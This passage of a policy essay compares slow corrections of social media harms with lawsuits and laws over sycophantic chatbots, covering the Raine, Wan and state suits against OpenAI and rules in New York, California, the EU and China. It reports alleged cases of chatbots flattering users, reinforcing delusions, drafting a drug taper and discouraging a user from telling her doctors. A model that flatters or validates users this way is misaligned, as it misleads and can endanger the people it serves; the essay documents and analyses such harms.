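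The EU has begun to reverse this. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to share data with qualified researchers, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing their access. The fine came 34 months after Twitter's announcement. Restoring researchers' ability to study a platform can therefore take about as long as fixing a product.

Court filings also describe research that Meta stopped. Reuters reported in November 2025 that school districts suing the company alleged it had worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study, code-named Project Mercury, in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram. Those who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings say that Meta ended the project and told staff that existing media coverage had tainted the results, while some of its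 researchers insisted privately that the findings were valid. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company stopped the project because the study's method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of selecting quotations to mislead.

Stone's objection is plausible, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and say so. But most experiments of this kind have the same weakness, and a company that wanted the answer could have run a longer study with better measures. The filings are also one side's selection from a large body of documents, and Meta settled with the states before a jury could weigh them.

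The lawsuits may discourage companies from studying how their products affect users. The states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal studies, as EPIC points out, so a company that had never studied its effect on teenagers would have been harder to sue. Meta's settlement partly deals with this by requiring an independent auditor with access to raw data and internal documents. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor's recommendations are generally not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told them that states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the audits will inform regulators but give little new information to parents deciding whether to allow Instagram.

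### Whether the delay was reasonable

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so it is unclear whether the slow response was a failure. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and has no link to a single app. After closing arguments, it had said that none of the plaintiff's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her mental health problems. She did not have to prove that it was, because the law required only that the companies' negligence be a "substantial factor" in her harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. A jury can reasonably find that in one person's case without settling whether social media has harmed her generation.

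The experimental evidence suggests that social media has modest average effects on well-being. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times from 2004 and found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. For most of that period Facebook had no ranked feed, so some of the harm may come from students comparing themselves with others, which a better ranking wouldn't fix. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the published research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

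The political evidence is mixed as well. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. Turning the ranked feed on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. People had followed activist accounts that the ranked feed showed them, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. If that result holds elsewhere, fixing a ranking system late won't undo the changes it has already caused.

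A small average can also hide serious harm to a few. If a platform made 2% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and few studies of this kind are nearly that large. The average results therefore can't rule out such a minority, though this doesn't show that one exists.

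Some early alarms have also been wrong. Many people believed that YouTube's recommendations gradually led ordinary viewers towards extreme politics. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people often reached extreme channels through links from other sites or their own subscriptions. A government that rushed to regulate on the earlier belief might have changed the recommendations without much changing the audience for those channels. A company's decision to change a product after an outcry also doesn't prove that the critics were right, because companies respond to outcries over small problems too.

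The date of a verdict is therefore a poor guide to when a correction happens, because courts are slow for reasons unrelated to the harm and companies often act while cases are pending. In September 2024, for example, almost two years before its settlement, Instagram moved teenagers into accounts with stricter default settings. These included reminders to stop after an hour and muted notifications at night. Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified for the states, is sceptical of the company's past measures and wants duties that require measurable results.

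Some of the delay was probably justified, since nobody in 2018 had good evidence about the ranking change, and a wrong rule would also have done harm. That defence is weaker for the years after 2020, because a company waiting for better evidence had good reason to finish its own experiment or run a sounder one. Meta was able to do so, as it showed when it opened its platforms to academics for the 2020 election studies.

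### What carries over to chatbots

As with chatbots, some social media problems were corrected faster than others. Misleading thumbnails and an unpopular Instagram redesign annoyed people who could see exactly what had changed, as the chatbot flattery of April 2025 did. Compulsive use and a gradual increase in anger took years to reach a court. The Twitter audit also suggests that developers can't solve sycophancy by replacing clicks with considered survey answers, since the tweets people said they valued may have been the ones that agreed with them.

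The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found should be weaker for chatbots. A student who leaves Instagram loses contact with friends who stay, but her friends' choice of chatbot hardly affects her. If she regrets using one, she can stop on her own. She may still stay because the chatbot remembers past conversations, or because she feels the attachment that GPT-4o's defenders described. Researchers could use Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's method to test whether people also use chatbots more than they would like, which is still an open question.

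Outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a social media feed. A feed depends on whom each person follows, so Milli and colleagues needed 806 volunteers to install software. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question with and without stating a mistaken belief. This advantage shrinks as chatbots adapt to stored information about each user.

The remedy that most directly addressed the ranking system has no obvious equivalent for chatbots, though. Regulators can require a platform to offer posts in chronological order, but chatbots have no such neutral option, because every answer reflects some choice about how to train the model. The other social media remedies, such as age limits, time limits and muted notifications, would transfer easily, but they wouldn't help an adult like the tenant, who got bad advice in one short conversation.

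American courts may also have more freedom to act on what a chatbot says than on how a feed ranks other people's posts. The New Mexico decree left Meta's ranking alone but ordered the company to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with children (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Chatbot lawsuits have so far moved faster than the social media cases.

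If the response to GPT-4o slowed to the pace seen with social media, it would come 59 months after the public evidence of April 2025, in March 2030. By then GPT-4o would have been gone from ChatGPT for four years. A court could still award damages and set terms for newer models, but it would have to judge GPT-4o from whatever records the company had kept.

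## Lawsuits and laws aimed at manipulative chatbots

Courts and legislatures have taken up chatbots sooner than they took up social media. New York's first duties on companion chatbots began about six months after the flattery scandal of April 2025, and California's began about eight months after it. The first binding duty on social media platforms came 23 months after the press published Meta's internal findings. But most of the new rules and claims concern children, suicide and warnings, and few would restrict companies from training or selecting models for users' approval.

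### Suits by families

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first prominent case in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She sued Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. According to Business Standard, she claimed that an emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot had played a part in his death. Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims go ahead. The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

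American product liability law covers products but not services, so much depends on which a chatbot is. The National Law Review reads the Garcia ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Both readings have some basis, because the judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas its characters expressed, and she ruled before hearing any evidence. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued, but adults kept the same product.

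Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, four months after their son's death. They allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed: to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed" (Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*). They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing about them (Greenbot, *ChatGPT gave teen suicide instructions before his death, lawsuit claims*).

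When the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. In a court filing that November, it denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The Raines want damages and court orders for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI responded without a court order, introducing parental controls in September 2025, a month after the family sued. The controls work only if a parent's account is linked to the child's. But OpenAI could adopt all three measures without changing how it trains its models.

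Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). If this is true, some employees recognised the fault almost a year before the rollback.

Since February 2026, a San Francisco court has coordinated twelve product liability cases over ChatGPT, including the Raines', and more are likely to join. The first request to coordinate the California cases covered eight, only two of which involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs object to what they call ChatGPT's sycophantic design. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". If the court agreed, product liability law would not apply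 to it.

### The Wan family's suit

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her anti-seizure medicine. She was about to lose her job and feared that the drug would make her speak badly in interviews. She died on or about 12 February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, alleging that GPT-4o had written a schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days and had at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

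The parents accuse OpenAI of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. The New York Times found in Wan's chat logs that she had raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors, according to Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). Her neurologist told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off the drug. No court has ruled on the allegations.

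OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used an older model that is no longer available. It said newer models are better at recognising situations that may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The claim about newer models is plausible because GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's sycophancy test and in the psychiatrists' comparison.

That reply may also help the family. People who sue over a defective design often try to show that the maker had a safer one available, and OpenAI had been offering GPT-5 since August 2025. Wan's parents cite an October 2025 company report in which GPT-5 handled emotional reliance and self-harm more safely, according to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*. The company report doesn't show that GPT-5 would have refused to plan the reduction,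 because stopping a medicine is a different kind of request.

If OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o after the August 2025 protest, Wan could not have used it in January, although another model might have given her similar advice. OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good the day after she died.

Her parents' lawyers also rely on OpenAI's public rulebook for model behaviour. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The lawyers argue that advice about prescription drugs should have been covered by an equally firm rule.

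Such a rule might have saved Wan. It would also block a lot of harmless help, since OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. It would protect users only on the subjects it named, so a model trained to please people would still reassure the tenant about his letter.

### Suits by US states

In December 2025, before any state had sued OpenAI, 42 state attorneys general (2025), the chief legal officers of their states, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI. They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. They came close to its cause when they blamed it on giving too much influence to training on human feedback, for example by rewarding thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

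The letter contained 16 demands. Several would affect training or the decision to release a model:

- Teach the people who rate answers about sycophancy.
- Test models for harmful sycophancy before release, and recall products that the company can't fix.
- Keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue.
- Submit to independent audits that regulators can review.
- Publish the specific changes made to training whenever the company detects sycophantic output.

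A company that adopted all this would go well beyond what any current American law on chatbots requires. But the attorneys general could only ask companies to commit by 16 January 2026 and warn that failing to act might break existing laws.

On 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General (2026) became the first attorney general to sue OpenAI, and he also named Altman personally. He alleges that ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it because longer conversations bring OpenAI more training data and paid subscriptions. One of his examples is Allan Brooks, who became convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told Brooks he would need the paid version to work out his theory, and he upgraded at once. A former OpenAI safety researcher later read the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

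Florida also cites weaker evidence, a Washington Post study of 47,000 conversations that found ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". A candid chatbot might do the same if most people asked it sensible questions.

Florida also describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed on purpose, while OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes it as a side effect of several changes. The state may not have to prove that this was deliberate, because its consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation if a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $1 million if it counted a hundred misleading advertisements, and $10 billion if it counted a million misled users.

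Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but they used the same outside lawyers and their complaints share large identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. Arizona alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). Idaho's attorney general argues that users' trust and dependence increased OpenAI's revenue from subscribers and advertisers (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*).

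OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and works with outside experts who review the chatbot's behaviour. In August 2026 it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the states' allegations may predate that version. The states say the current version is not clearly less dangerous.

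Oregon followed on 17 November, suing OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI designed sycophantic replies to hook users. It also cites Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's new teenage version, which offered no help, not even a hotline number, for 25% of the more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response.

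| Suit | Harm alleged | Filed | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character.AI | Death of a 14-year-old, February 2024 | October 2024 | Settled before any ruling on the merits |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Death of a 16-year-old, April 2025 | August 2025 | Part of the coordinated California cases |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Deception, dependence, violence and deaths | June 2026 | Pending |
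| Eight states v. OpenAI | False claims of safety, harm to children and others | October 2026 | Pending in eight state courts |
| Wan v. OpenAI | Death of a 31-year-old, February 2026 | October 2026 | Pending |
| Oregon v. OpenAI | Harm to children, deception of parents | November 2026 | Pending |

### What a judgment could change

A company found to have made false safety claims can stop making them without changing its chatbot. Florida's more specific requests have this weakness. The state asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and from collecting data on children under 13 without telling parents and getting their consent. It also asks for a general order against the unfair practices it describes, which a judge could read broadly or narrowly.

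The eight states go further and ask for orders that would change how ChatGPT operates, especially with young users, and for the profits that OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also make a demand that has little to do with flattery. They want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

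In April 2026, a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT asked a California court to order safeguards against the chatbot reinforcing delusions, according to Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A judge who granted such an order would need a way to check compliance, and would probably start with OpenAI's own tests.

Damages could affect training indirectly. If each death linked to an agreeable answer cost OpenAI enough, its managers would have a reason to accept lower approval scores. But the company would pay mainly for harms that lawyers can prove. According to an article on Mondaq, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims in an online gambling case in December 2025 because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Under such a rule, a user who lost a friend, a flat or a year to a false theory would struggle to win damages, and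 such losses are probably far more common than deaths.

Cause is also hard to prove. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Wans have a better chance of proving cause because they have evidence that few people harmed by agreeable advice will have. Their daughter's chats set out a schedule, and a test after her death found very little of the drug in her blood.

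### What the new rules require

New York and California have laws that set specific duties for companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may count as one. The EU's broader ban on manipulation has been in force since February 2025.

| Rule | What companies must do | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer the user to crisis services, and remind users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a person | Training, flattery, age checks |
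| California, from January 2026 | Publish and follow a similar crisis procedure. For users known to be minors, prompt a break every three hours and limit sexual content. Report yearly from July 2027 | Training, flattery, design for engagement |
| EU AI Act, from February 2025 | Not sell or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Milder harm, and advice that backs a decision the user had already made |
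| China, from July 2026 (as drafted in December 2025) | Not aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, prompt a break after two hours, and bring in a person when a user talks of suicide | Ordinary wrongful agreement in short conversations |

The American reminders are unlikely to do much about sycophancy, since labels changed people's judgement very little in the warning experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. Few people will see the three-hour reminder. OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, although a few may spend many hours.

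Crisis referrals are more useful, because a hotline number is easy to provide and may reach someone in time. But a chatbot can give referrals and still have the fault, as happened in Adam Raine's conversations. California will have companies report their number of referrals each year, and conversations like his would add to the count. Californians can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which makes the law stronger than a reporting duty alone.

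The EU's ban comes closest to covering approval-driven manipulation, but a regulator would have to show that the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It would also have to show that these techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Finally, that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

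The ban can apply whether the harm is the purpose or only the effect, and according to the European Commission's guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The ban would still not cover the tenant's case, because he had decided to stop paying his rent before he asked about the letter. It might cover Wan's if a regulator accepted that the schedule led her to do something she would not have done alone.

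Companies that break the EU's ban on manipulative AI face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have had the power to impose these fines since August 2025, but many member states missed the deadline for naming an authority to do so, and no fine on a chatbot company under the ban is publicly known. European regulators have acted faster under older law. Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, and in 2025 it fined the developer €5 million, partly for inadequate age checks. That case concerned data and children and did not address how the app learned to please adults.

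China's draft regulated chatbot design more extensively than any American statute. It barred companies from making emotional dependence or control of users' psychology a design goal, and from training models on users' conversations without separate consent. The second rule could reduce the supply of approval data, though many users will agree to a consent request without reading it. The draft also banned content that the government considers a threat to national security, so the same officials who protect users from manipulation by companies also control what a chatbot may tell users about the state.

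The US Federal Trade Commission has so far mostly sought information about manipulative chatbots rather than ordering companies to change them. In September 2025 it required seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The commission used a power meant for studies, which compels companies to answer but not to change their products. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* cites the inquiry as one reason concern about friendly chatbots extends beyond one company.

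### Where the evidence comes from

| Evidence | Who uses it | How approval-seeking could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | The Raines, the Wans, Florida's prosecutors | The text is exact, but relatives usually read it only after a disaster |
| Internal documents | The multistate investigation of OpenAI | A company that treats approval as success may never have measured the harm |
| Company reports | The 2025 letter, the Wans, California's regulators from 2027 | The company chooses what to count |
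| Complaints | State consumer offices, the Federal Trade Commission | People who enjoy harmful advice don't complain |
| Outside tests | Oregon | Testers must guess which users to imitate, and companies can train for the test |

Chat logs are the strongest evidence because the user's opinion of the conversation doesn't alter them. Florida's prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading the Florida State University gunman's chats. But logs reach a court only when someone suspects the chatbot, so regulators see the worst cases and few ordinary ones.

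On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, seeking records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI says it is cooperating. The records may reveal the A/B test results and staff warnings that outsiders know about only from interviews.

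In their letter, the attorneys general relied on OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 rollback to identify thumbs-up data as the cause. Several states have since sued OpenAI, while companies that explained nothing gave them less to quote. After the next such failure, a lawyer might well advise a developer to say less. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every developer to publish an account of such failures, as the attorneys general had asked.

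### Lobbying and attempts to block state laws

The slow-failure claim is sometimes read as a prediction that companies will end up controlling the regulators, and California offers some support for that reading. An early version of its companion law would have required companies to prevent chatbots from using unpredictable rewards or otherwise encouraging more use. Legislators dropped that provision, the one that dealt most directly with engagement, before passing the bill. They also dropped a duty to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide unprompted.

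A second California bill, AB 1064, addressed sycophancy without using the term. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritize validating a child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, or pursue engagement at the expense of its safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, the same day he signed the weaker law. According to the campaign group Tech Oversight California, technology companies and their associations had spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against that year's chatbot measures and similar ones.

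Newsom had a reasonable objection to the bill, so the veto doesn't prove regulatory capture. He said the bill might in effect ban children from using chatbots altogether. Every model that Cheng and colleagues tested sometimes endorsed bad conduct, so a company could hardly have promised that its chatbot never would. A rule that limited how often a chatbot could do so on an agreed test would have been easier to defend, but no such test existed.

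The industry has had less success in Washington than its spending might suggest. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Technology companies favoured federal control because it would spare them from having to follow different rules in different states, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's and California's laws stayed in force.

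The states' willingness to sue is further evidence against outright capture. Of the eight attorneys general who sued in October, seven are Republicans, from the president's party, and Arizona's is a Democrat. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*. OpenAI responded to the suits by calling for industry-wide policies. Common rules would keep developers of candid chatbots from losing customers to developers of flattering ones, but if OpenAI waits for those rules before changing anything, the delay in correcting manipulation will grow.

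Trump's order called for a federal law that would override many state rules but not child-safety laws. If Congress passed such a law, states could still require age checks and crisis referrals for teenagers. But they might lose the power to limit approval-based training for all users, including adults such as Wan and the tenant.
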